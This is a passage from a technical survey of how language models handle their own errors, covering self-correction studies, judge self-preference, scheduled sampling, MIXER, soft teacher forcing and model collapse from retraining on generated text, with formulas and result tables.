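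Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, distinguished between noticing an error and avoiding its consequences. They planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other runs, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or part of a memory block. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, repeating the claim under one of these outside labels raised the rate of explicit rejection by 23 to 93 percentage points. With Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic, the rate rose from 0% to 86.7% when the copy was in the memory block. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely raised the rate in the one model tested.

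Final-answer accuracy hardly changed, because the models often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one. A model may therefore rely on its mistake less often than a low rate of explicit correction suggests. Each combination also had only 30 problems, chosen because the model had failed to correct the claim when it was not told to audit.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues used problems that the model normally solved and counted how often its final answer adopted a planted claim. Qwen2.5-72B adopted about 83% of arithmetic claims placed in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of those placed under an outside label. This is more direct evidence that attribution can make a model follow an error, though the test covered only one model and one type of problem. The outside label also did not protect the model reliably, since one sentence telling it to trust its memory raised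 adoption from 3.3% to 70%. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that such a role effect may explain why a note in the user's turn helped their agents more than a correct value in the agent's own record.

### Training on examples of correction

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the reference answers used in fine-tuning, which rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in eight datasets. The median count per answer was zero in the five ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning traces.

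He then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces from one of those collections, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's turn and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's turn. The fall accounts for a little of the reduction in the blind spot, but most of it came from the model correcting more errors in its own turn.

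This fine-tuning used teacher forcing, since the model wrote neither the prefixes nor the targets. Teacher forcing can therefore teach a model to correct errors in its own turn if the reference text shows errors being corrected. This weakens the argument that a model must train on its own prefixes to learn to recover. It is also consistent with the small or negative blind spots that Tsui found in reasoning models, although these models differ from the others in more than their exposure to corrections.

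### Judging one's own answers

Developers often use language models as judges, and earlier studies found that these models favour their own output. Such a preference would be another reason why a model keeps its wrong answers. But a judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to grade it, and would then choose wrong answers whoever wrote them.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two, then replaced it with another model's equally poor answer and asked again. Self-preference is the difference:

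P(judge prefers its own poor answer) − P(judge prefers another model's poor answer)

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, which was 0.3 points above the control. For Llama-3.3-70B the probability was 65.4%, which was 23.3 points above the control. Most of the reported bias therefore came from poor judgement on hard questions, but some of the larger models did favour their own errors.

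Authorship labels affect recent models' judgments even when real authorship does not. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored one another's choices from 1 to 7. The fixed wording prevented judges from recognising their own style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With labels, choices marked "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and those marked "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them.

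A prompt that gives a model a false identity can reverse its preference. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o received false cues about which model it was. In three of four versions of the test, it then assigned every positive word to Gemini and every negative word to GPT.

However, a higher rating does not necessarily make a model keep a wrong answer. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) showed models the same answers labelled as their own or another model's. The "own" label raised reliability ratings by an average of 0.105 points on a seven-point scale across 40 model versions. When the task was to give the right answer instead of rate it, all 34 versions in the comparison corrected every wrong answer under both labels. The errors may have been too easy to reveal a difference between the labels.

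*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) used drafts that the models had written themselves. Each draft broke an instruction, such as to write only in capitals, and a program had confirmed that a proposed edit fixed it. The model that wrote the draft decided whether to accept the edit in the same conversation, and a different model decided in a fresh one. Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference that chance could explain. The comparison models varied widely in strictness, and the sample could not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. The task was also easier than unaided self-correction, because the model only had to accept a fix it was given.

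### From confidence to error

Lower entropy on a model's own text does not imply lower accuracy. Suppose a model has written "3 × 17 is 41". If it gives one next token a probability of 0.99, its entropy is about 0.06 nats, whether that token builds on the 41 or is a "Wait" that begins a correction. G. and Lindsey did not measure accuracy, and many of their questions have no single right answer. Tsui measured correction, as did Chen and colleagues, but their main tests used errors that the tested model had not written.

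An experiment could combine the two by starting with a model's real mistakes on problems with known answers. For each mistake, the researchers would find another model's solution to the same problem with the same mistake, and cut both solutions off just after it. The first model would then continue each solution, with both placed in its own turn. The researchers would record its entropy and whether it built on the mistake, corrected it or made a new one. Matching the mistakes matters because a model's own errors come mostly from problems it finds hard. Repeating the test with both solutions in the user's turn would separate the effect of authorship from that of role. Running it on the OLMo-3 checkpoints would show whether the correction rate changes at the same stages as the entropy.

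The researchers could use the surprise patterns to test cause and effect by pushing the model's activity towards low surprise as it reads the mistake. If it then corrected fewer mistakes, its low surprise at familiar text would be one reason it leaves mistakes uncorrected. If its entropy fell but it corrected just as many, the extra confidence would not be hindering correction.

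## Training trials: own prefixes with reference targets

If models rely on their own mistakes because they were trained only on text from other sources, training them on prefixes they generated should help. Scheduled sampling tests this most directly, because it puts the model's own output in the prefixes but still takes every target from the reference text. It has produced small gains on many tasks and none on others. The trials also do not support the concern that such training teaches a model to stay consistent with its own output. Theory and measurements both suggest that it makes the model rely less on its prefix.

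### A coin flip for every token

Samy Bengio and three colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. At each position in a reference text, the network reads the true previous token with probability ρ and otherwise reads a token drawn from its own prediction. In both cases, the target is the reference token. If a caption begins "a dog runs" and the network draws "cat" at the second position, it may read "a cat", but it still trains to predict "runs".

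An untrained network's samples are little better than random words, so ρ starts near 1 and falls as training proceeds. Bengio and colleagues describe three schedules, in which i is the number of updates so far and k and c are constants:

Linear: ρ = max(ρ_min, k − c · i)

Exponential: ρ = kⁱ, with k < 1

Inverse sigmoid: ρ = k / (k + e^(i/k)), with k ≥ 1

With an inverse sigmoid schedule and k = 1,000, ρ stays above 0.99 for about the first 2,300 updates, falls to 0.5 at about 6,900 and reaches 0.04 by 10,000.

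Each update treats the sampled token as a fixed input. If the model predicts "runs" poorly, the update changes how it continues from "a cat" but does not make "cat" more or less likely. The method therefore does not train the model to write words that make its later words easier to predict.

### Captions and parse trees

Bengio and colleagues trained a network to caption photographs, using 75,000 images with five human captions each. They scored it on 5,000 other images with BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of up to four words a caption shares with the human ones.

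| Previous word during training | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Always the true word | 28.8 |
| Scheduled mix of true words and the model's own | 30.6 |
| Scheduled mix of true words and random words | 29.2 |
| Always the model's own word | 11.2 |

The random words serve as a control, because any unreliable input may stop a network from memorising its training captions, even if it doesn't resemble the network's own mistakes. Random words produced 0.4 points of the 1.8-point gain in BLEU-4 and about half the gain in CIDEr, another measure, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on the model's own mistakes. The control isn't perfectly matched, because a word drawn from the model is often the true one, while a random word from a dictionary of 8,857 almost never is.

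In a second task, the network turned sentences into parse trees, which show their grammatical structure. Scheduled sampling raised the F1 score from 86.54 to 88.08. F1 combines the share of the network's tree parts that are correct with the share of the correct parts it finds. With only 40,000 training sentences, the network was prone to overfitting, and Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the gain came from less overfitting or from a smaller mismatch between training and use. Training the network only on its own prefixes failed here too, and its output was often not a valid tree.

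### A target that no longer fits

Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that scheduled sampling takes its targets from a reference text fixed in advance, even when the model's own words no longer line up with it. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". DAgger avoids this because its expert looks at what the learner has done before naming the next action.

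The effect on a mistake in reasoning is less obviously bad. Suppose the reference for the bottle sum is "3 × 17 is 51, and adding 9 gives 60", and the model writes 41 instead of 51. The later targets still lead to 60, so training pushes the model to give the right total even though it contradicts the 41. This makes the model less consistent with its own text. The targets also never include a correction, because the reference contains none.

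### Huszár's two-symbol proof

Misaligned targets remain a problem however much data a model has. Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, proved this for texts of two symbols, x₁ and x₂. Let P be the true distribution and Q the model's. If the model reads the true first symbol z, the second symbol in the reference follows P(x₂ | z), as it should. If the model reads a symbol of its own, the target still comes from a reference pair whose first symbol the model hasn't seen. Over many such pairs, the targets follow P(x₂), the overall frequency of each second symbol, whatever the model wrote first. Apart from a constant, the average loss is

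KL[P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)] + ρ · E₁ + (1 − ρ) · E₂

E₁ = average over z from P of KL[P(x₂ | z) ‖ Q(x₂ | z)]

E₂ = average over z from Q of KL[P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂ | z)]

E₁ is smallest when the model uses the first symbol correctly, and E₂ when it ignores the first symbol. The model has to compromise. If its distribution for the first symbol is correct, the best compromise is

Q(x₂ | z) = ρ · P(x₂ | z) + (1 − ρ) · P(x₂)

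For example, suppose the only texts are aa and bb, each occurring half the time. A model trained by teacher forcing can learn this distribution exactly. If training uses only the model's own prefixes (ρ = 0), the best model gives a and b equal probability as the second symbol, so aa, ab, ba and bb each make up a quarter of its output. With ρ = 0.5, the second symbol matches the first with probability 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75. The other quarter of the model's output is ab or ba, which never occur in the data, and further training on this objective would not remove them.

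For longer texts, Huszár suggests that the objective favours a network that learns which symbols are common at each position and ignores the earlier symbols. Such a network needs only "a simple counter". Its earlier mistakes would hardly affect its later output, but it would also make no use of earlier output that was correct. A model that solves a problem in steps depends on its correct earlier steps, so this would harm it more than a model that writes captions.

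The method still won a captioning competition in 2015. Huszár guessed that training had stopped before reaching the optimum, and that the schedule and the network's design happened to help. The photograph also matters, although his proof leaves it out. When the model has an input, the symbol frequencies in the formula become frequencies given that input, so the more the input determines the text, the less a model loses by ignoring its prefix.

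### Measured reliance on the prefix

A speech experiment by Bengio and colleagues fits this prediction. The network assigned one of 180 labels to each short slice of a recording, and the same label usually applied to several slices in a row. After teacher forcing, it mislabelled 15.0% of slices when given the true previous labels, but 46.0% when given its own. After training with only its own previous labels as input, the figures were 34.6% and 35.8%. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the teacher-forced network had relied too much on the previous labels and too little on the sound, while the other network "effectively ignores its own predictions".

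This is good evidence, for one task, that teacher forcing can make a model depend too heavily on its prefix. It also suggests why training only on the model's own prefixes worked here but failed for captions. The right label for a slice depends on the sound at that moment, so the reference target stays correct whatever the network output earlier, and it serves the same purpose as the expert's label in DAgger.

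Translation is closer to ordinary text generation, because the right next word depends on both the source sentence and the words already written. Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested Huszár's claim on translation models. They attributed each predicted word partly to the source sentence and partly to the prefix, in shares that add up to 1. As the output grew longer, teacher-forced models relied less on the source and more on the prefix, especially when given an unrelated prefix. Models trained with scheduled sampling shifted less.

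The researchers also compared translation quality with the model's own prefixes and with true ones. These are the BLEU scores of transformers translating from German to English:

| Training | Own prefixes | True prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 34.08 | 35.96 |
| Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 |

Scheduled sampling gained 0.57 points on own prefixes and lost 6.12 on true ones. The same pattern appeared with an older type of network and with Vietnamese. Korakakis and Vlachos consider the lower reliance on the prefix useful in translation, since the source sentence is always correct and the model's own words may not be. They describe the loss on true prefixes as forgetting, in which new training overwrites an earlier skill. But Huszár's formula predicts such a loss even without forgetting. In the two-symbol example with ρ = 0.5, the best model follows a correct first symbol only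 75% of the time.

Their remedy penalises changes to the weights that matter most for predicting from true prefixes. It raised the score on own prefixes to 35.19. A model can therefore benefit from training on its own text while staying close to what it learned by teacher forcing.

### A score for the whole output

Ranzato and colleagues dealt with the misaligned target by dropping word-by-word targets for the words the model writes itself. Their method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), starts with ordinary teacher forcing. It then lets the model write the last two or three words of each text and keeps teacher forcing for the rest. The model learns the words it writes by reinforcement learning, from a score for the whole output. Its share grows in stages. For a 15-word text, it might write the last three words, then the last six, and so on up to all 15.

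The score measures overlap with the reference. For summaries it was ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also appear in the output. If the reference is "I took a long walk", the output "I took a walk" contains two of its four two-word sequences and scores 50%. Adding a second "walk" to the output doesn't raise the score, so the training no longer favours it.

| Task and measure | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
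|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, scheduled sampling alone achieved about 80% of MIXER's gain, which suggests that most of the gain came from changing the prefixes. In summarisation, scheduled sampling made the model worse, so MIXER's gain there more likely came from training on the score. The gradual start also mattered, since reinforcement learning from an untrained network made no progress.

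Using a score as the reward optimises a model for that particular measure of quality. When Ranzato and colleagues rewarded summaries for ROUGE-2, the summaries scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 from ordinary teacher forcing. Rewarding BLEU instead raised the BLEU score to 9.32. Neither ROUGE-2 nor BLEU measures whether a summary is true. One article reported that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures, and MIXER's headline began "greece does not take radical measures". The headline shares many words with the article but falsely states the condition in its warning as fact.

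Recent work has revived MIXER's schedule for reasoning models. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) gives the model a long opening from a reference solution, lets it write the rest, and shortens the opening during training. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) measures the opening by how much of the solution's hard-to-predict content it contains, instead of by its length. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) applies a related idea to training on general text. The model writes the next stretch of a document, and a judge compares it with the real one without requiring a word-for-word match.

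### Schmidt's reply

Schmidt (2019) argues in *Generalization in Generation* that what people call exposure bias is a failure to generalise, meaning that the model handles unseen text badly by some standard other than likelihood. A large enough network can match its training distribution by teacher forcing alone, so reading true prefixes is not in itself an obstacle. Likelihood on a test set is a poor way to detect this failure, because a model that gives probability to a sentence outside the test set loses the same score whether the sentence is sensible or nonsense. On this view, the proposed remedies for exposure bias help because they are forms of regularisation, which makes training harder so that a model memorises less.

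Schmidt's own trial, on a million sentences from books, is consistent with this. When a plain language model's own predictions replaced 1% of the words it read, its test loss per sentence fell from 53.01 to 52.90. For a variant with an extra random input, the loss fell from 52.66 to 52.60 when 1% of the words were its own, but rose to 52.89 at 10%. The variant's loss on the training sentences rose with the share of its own words, as one would expect from regularisation.

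These losses were measured on reference prefixes, and Arora and colleagues found that such losses are a poor guide to how errors accumulate in generated text, so the trial can't rule out a larger benefit during generation. Regularisation also doesn't fully explain the captioning results, since random words helped less than the model's own. But it probably accounts for part of the gain from scheduled sampling, and that part wouldn't be evidence that models had learned to recover from their mistakes.

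### Transformers

Scheduled sampling suits recurrent networks, which process one token at a time anyway. With a transformer, sampling tokens one by one loses the speed of parallel training. The usual solution, which *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes, uses two passes. In the first, the model reads the reference and predicts every token in parallel. In the second, it reads a mixture of these predictions and the true tokens, and is trained to predict the reference tokens. Later variants set the share of predictions by position in the output, as in *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), or by the model's confidence, as in *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021).

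With this shortcut, each prediction in the first pass follows a true prefix, so in the second pass the model practises on isolated errors but not on errors that grew out of earlier ones. Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, proved that enough further passes, with no true tokens mixed in, reproduce real generation exactly. They then varied the number of passes in a dialogue task. With half the tokens coming from the model, the average BLEU score was 14.55 after either one pass or ten, compared with 14.11 for teacher forcing, so more realistic chains of mistakes brought no further gain. The score again fell sharply when the model's tokens replaced all the true ones, to 5.63 with one pass and 3.95 with real token-by-token sampling.

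Results on other tasks were mixed. Duckworth and colleagues' best dialogue setting gained 0.62 points on average, although the figure in the abstract is 1.6. A small summarisation model improved, but a larger one improved only when it always chose the most likely next word, and got worse with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once. In English–German translation, teacher forcing scored 28.74 and the new method 28.57, and adjusting the settings didn't help. Duckworth and colleagues suspected that translations were too short to benefit, but Korakakis and Vlachos found gains in translation, so length can't be the whole explanation.

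### Large language models

Token-by-token scheduled sampling is very slow for a model with billions of parameters. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports over an hour per batch for a 7-billion-parameter model. Its alternative, batch-scheduled sampling, prepares the mixed texts between rounds of training and takes about seven and a half minutes per batch. It takes only 20% of the tokens in these texts from the model and adds ordinary teacher forcing to the loss, which limits the distortion Huszár described.

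With Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 56.76% to 60.22% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, and from 13.11% to 14.59% on the harder MATH set. Adding random noise to the inputs lowered both scores, so noise alone doesn't explain the gain. Extra training might explain some of it, since Cen and colleagues describe the new method as an additional epoch on top of ordinary fine-tuning. On general questions, they also gave ordinary fine-tuning more training, which improved its results, but it still did worse than the new method.

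The advantage did not always last. After further training on preferred and rejected answers, the model first trained with batch-scheduled sampling beat a GPT-4 baseline in 13.87% of comparisons, and the model first trained with ordinary fine-tuning did so in 14.06%. In summarisation, the gain before this further training was only about one percentage point.

A newer trial, *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026), found a smaller effect. It fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on worked solutions to mathematics problems and ran each method five times. Its version of scheduled sampling sometimes replaced the true token with a weighted mixture of the model's five most likely tokens. The figures are average accuracy.

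| Training | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 44.70% | 14.44% | 59.86% | 38.19% |
| Scheduled sampling | 46.38% | 15.04% | 59.78% | 39.45% |
| Soft teacher forcing | 49.28% | 16.20% | 61.49% | 42.06% |

Only the gain from scheduled sampling on GSM8K was larger than the usual variation between runs. Random noise at its best level produced about half that gain, much as random words had in captioning.

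Soft teacher forcing, their own method, blends the true token with the model's prediction instead of choosing between them:

input = α · (the model's weighted mixture) + (1 − α) · (the true token)

The program draws α at random, usually close to 0 or 1. The two-symbol example suggests why blending might work better than the mixture alone. If the model assigns equal probability to a and b, its mixture is half a and half b, so at α = 1 the input doesn't show which symbol came first. At α = 0.5, a true a gives an input of three quarters a and one quarter b, and a true b gives the reverse, so the model can still learn that the second symbol matches the first. In the experiment, fixing α at 1 removed the whole gain on GSM8K.

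The method raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.1 to 4.1 points in all seven models that Fahes and colleagues tested. But accuracy fell when they used many passes to make the prefixes more like the model's real output. These gains are therefore weak evidence that a model benefits from practice on its own mistakes, especially since the model never has to continue from a wrong token with no trace of the right one.

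### Targets that respond to the model's text

Cen and colleagues also tried changing the targets to suit the model's own answers. In reference-answer correction, the model first writes a complete answer. Then, given the question and the reference answer, it predicts each token of its earlier answer again. Where the two versions differ, the new token becomes a target.

In one problem, the model had to multiply $160,000 by 3 and add $2,000. It wrote 484000, and the second reading suggested 482000. The target after "48" is therefore "2" instead of "4". After the wrong "4", both versions continue with zeros, so training skips those positions. The example makes the mistake less likely but doesn't teach the model what to do after making it.

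The correction can also be incoherent. In a problem about a fence, the model wrongly multiplied 80 by 20 by 8. The correct answer was 800, so the new target after the equals sign was "8", which contradicts the working because the product is 12,800. This is the opposite of the frying-pan example, in which the teacher accepted a wrong conclusion because it followed from an earlier error. The method still did better than batch-scheduled sampling on general questions, with a win rate of 10.37% against 9.07%, but slightly worse on both mathematics sets. Without teacher forcing in the loss, its win rate fell to 3.24%.

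On-policy self-distillation, which *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced for reasoning models, extends this approach. The teacher is a copy of the student that is also given the reference solution, and it supplies a target at each position in the student's text. *Shuffled OPSD* (2026) treats the student's sampled tokens as fixed when it computes the update, as scheduled sampling did. But if the reference is "I took a long walk" and the student has written "I took a walk", the teacher can supply a full stop as the next target, where scheduled sampling would supply a second "walk".

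The teacher's predictions still depend on which reference solution it is given. In *One Teacher, Many Views*, Saadi and Wang (2026) held the problem and the student's text fixed and swapped one valid solution for another. The teacher's probabilities could change substantially, because a solution contains a particular choice and order of steps as well as the answer. A student working through a different but correct solution may therefore get targets that push it towards the reference's steps. Saadi and Wang average the teacher's predictions over several partial versions of the solution, and report more stable targets and better results on mathematics and science problems.

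## Training trials: repeated training on the model's own text

In scheduled sampling, the reference text still supplies every target. A developer can instead have a model write whole texts and then train it on them by ordinary next-token prediction, so that the model supplies both the prefixes and the targets. This should make it easy to see whether training on its own output makes a model favour its own mistakes. When the texts are plain samples and nobody selects among them, the average update is zero. The damage researchers have found comes largely from chance, from ways of generating text that favour likely words, and from discarding the original data.

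### Why the average update is zero

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to a text y. Training on y moves the model's settings in the direction ∇ log p(y), which makes y more likely. Averaged over the texts the model writes, this direction is

Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because ∇ log p = ∇p / p, and the last because probabilities always add up to 1.

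Suppose that after "3 × 17 is" a model writes 41 with probability 0.7 and 51 with probability 0.3. Training on a sampled 41 raises the model's internal score for 41 by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and training on a sampled 51 lowers that score by an amount proportional to 0.7. The wrong answer, 41, is sampled more often but has a smaller effect each time. The average change is therefore proportional to 0.7 · 0.3 − 0.3 · 0.7 = 0, so on average the training does not make the model more likely to write 41.

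This holds only if the current version of the model wrote the text and the program sampled from its unaltered probabilities. Many programs sample at a lower temperature or only from the most likely tokens, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that these settings remove rare text from the next training set. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds. In the example, the odds of 41 rise from 7:3 to 49:9, so 84% of the samples are wrong. If a new model learns these proportions and the program samples from it the same way, 97% of the samples are wrong, and after another round 99.9% are. This kind of self-training does strengthen the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

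### What chance does over many rounds

Even plain samples change the model, because a finite sample rarely matches its source exactly. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. If ten rolls include no 2 and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never roll a 2 again. Any given number has a 16% chance of disappearing this way. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeating the process always ends with a single outcome, and that the chance of ending with a particular outcome equals its original probability.

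This result implies that a model's answers can lose all their variety while their average accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly 30% of the time, and its answers to each question go through this process independently. For each question, the model ends up always giving the same answer. About 300 of those answers are right, so its average accuracy is still about 30%. The loss of variety can still make majority voting less accurate. If the model had started at 60% on each question, a majority vote over many samples would have been right on nearly every question before the collapse, but on only about 600 afterwards.

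A bell curve shows how fast this happens. Suppose the model is just a mean and a variance, fitted by maximum likelihood to n numbers, and each round fits a new model to n numbers drawn from the previous one. The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean instead of the true one. If σ² is the original variance, then after t rounds

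expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ · σ²

expected squared error of the mean = [1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ] · σ²

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. By then the mean has moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, compared with 0.1 after the first fit. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, even when it is estimated with an unbiased formula. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression, unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stay in use.

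The mean has no preferred direction as it wanders. If the first fit is 0.1 too high, the next one is also 0.1 too high on average, and it is as likely to move back towards the truth as away from it. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, derive the same pattern for a simple language model that estimates how often each token follows a given prefix. If Rₜ is the expected squared error after t rounds of n samples each, then

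Rₜ = R₀ + (1 − 1/n) · Rₜ₋₁

The first term is new sampling error, and the second is error inherited from the previous round. Each round therefore keeps earlier errors and adds new ones, but an error gains no advantage from being the model's own. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on its own text will confirm its biases, which is right in the sense that the biases persist.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove that, for a broad class of losses, no estimate made from a model's own samples can beat the best estimate available from the original data. But the first round of training may not have found that best estimate, so further training can still help a model make better use of the original data.

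### Collapse in small language models

Shumailov and colleagues made the term "model collapse" widely known through their experiments. They distinguish early collapse, in which rare content disappears, from late collapse, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue every 64-token passage for another 64 tokens. They trained the next model on those continuations, and so on for nine generations.

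Perplexity on real articles started at about 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when the later models trained on none of the original data, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of it. Given a passage about medieval church-building, the first model wrote about Perpendicular Revival architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

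Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, which suggests a loss of variety, but also more text that the first model would almost never have produced. The researchers did not measure whether the text was true. They generated the text with a five-way beam search, which favours likely text, so chance was probably not the only cause of the narrowing. Repetition alone doesn't explain the rise in perplexity, because a penalty on repeated phrases made the results worse.

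Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models*, updated GPT-2 on each text it wrote. Its loss on its own text fell almost to zero, while its loss on Wikipedia text rose. After 100 updates it was writing variations on one sentence about a "final" release, and after 133 it only repeated itself. Larger versions of GPT-2 collapsed sooner. However, both sampling noise and narrowing were strong in this setup, because each update used a single text sampled at a temperature of 0.8 from the 500 most likely tokens.

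*Learning by Surprise* (2024) measured the loss of variety token by token. By the fifth round, more than half of the model's top predictions on Wikipedia text had a probability above 0.9. On scientific abstracts, fewer than half did, even after ten rounds. These figures do not measure accuracy, because a wrong token can also have a high probability.

### Keeping the old data

Developers rarely throw away all their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping it matters in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained a series of small transformers from scratch, starting with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each later model trained either on the previous model's stories alone or on those stories plus all the earlier data.

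When new stories replaced old ones, the loss on held-out original stories rose from round to round, and it rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When new stories were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger dataset doesn't fully explain this difference, because the loss still rose, though more slowly, when the researchers used an equally large dataset written only by the latest model. The original stories helped because they came from a source that the later models could not change. Human authorship doesn't explain the stability, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories.

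Linear regression shows why accumulating data limits the error. We can take the squared error caused by sampling noise in the first fit as one unit and measure how much each later round adds.

| Data used in round i | Error added in round i | Total after 100 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch from the latest model | 1 | 100 | None |
| i batches from the latest model | 1/i | 5.2 | None |
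| All i batches so far, including the original | 1/i² | 1.63 | π²/6, or about 1.64 |

With accumulation, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the fit 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The errors already in the data remain. In a separate trial on images of faces, accumulation preserved large differences such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared from the generated images. Variety can therefore still shrink even when accumulation greatly slows the rise in error.

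### How much new data is enough

Web data usually mixes new human text with model output, and nothing labels which is which. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied this case for bell curves when all the old data remain in use. Let rₜ be the share of real data in round t's new batch and wₜ the batch's share of all the data so far. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if

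r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃ + … = ∞

With batches of equal size, wₜ shrinks roughly as 1/t. A constant 1% share of real data is then enough, because the sum of 0.01/t grows without limit. A share that falls as 1/ln t is also enough, but one that falls as 1/√t is not. With no new real data, the expected squared error of the mean stays between its starting value and twice that value.

Convergence can be too slow to be useful. With only real data, halving the squared error of the mean takes twice as much data. If 90% of each new batch comes from the model, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99%, about 10¹⁵ times as much.

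Adding some new real data also helps when the old data is gone. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's model, with 1,000 samples per round and no new real data, the error approaches 1,000 times its starting value. If 10% of each batch is real, the error levels off at about 5.2 times its starting value.

Models also train on each other's text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on which models learn from which. A model that learns only from itself collapses. A second model that learns from both the first and a stable source also collapses, because the first keeps passing on its errors. "Collapse" here means a much larger error than the same amount of natural data would give, so the text need not be repetitive or uniform.

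### A trial with OLMo-2

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested larger models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They chose OLMo-2 because its original training data are public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them. It started each text either from nothing or from 3 or 64 tokens of the original data. These are the results when it started from nothing:

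| Model | Average of six tests | MMLU | Natural Questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B at the start | 59.9 | 59.8 | 29.0 | 11.04 |
| 7B after one round | 59.5 | 59.9 | 28.3 | 11.34 |
| 7B after three rounds | 58.6 | 59.4 | 26.0 | 11.84 |
| 13B at the start | 65.3 | 63.4 | 34.5 | 9.61 |
| 13B after one round | 64.5 | 62.9 | 33.7 | 9.32 |
| 13B after three rounds | 63.6 | 61.9 | 33.0 | 10.24 |

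The 7B model's score fell most on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge. A few scores rose briefly. For example, when the texts began with 64 original tokens, its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, rose from 81.3 to 81.8 after one round. But the average over the six tests fell in every setting. The 13B model's perplexity appears to improve after one round, but this is doubtful because a separate comparison of the same two models shows it worsening from 10.50 to 10.60.

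Training on a billion tokens of real text with the same settings raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3, so the training settings don't explain the losses. Reduced variety doesn't seem to explain them either, since Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the diversity of the generated text and the test scores. They attribute the losses to the quality of the text. GPT-4o rated the original data above the 7B model's text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third.

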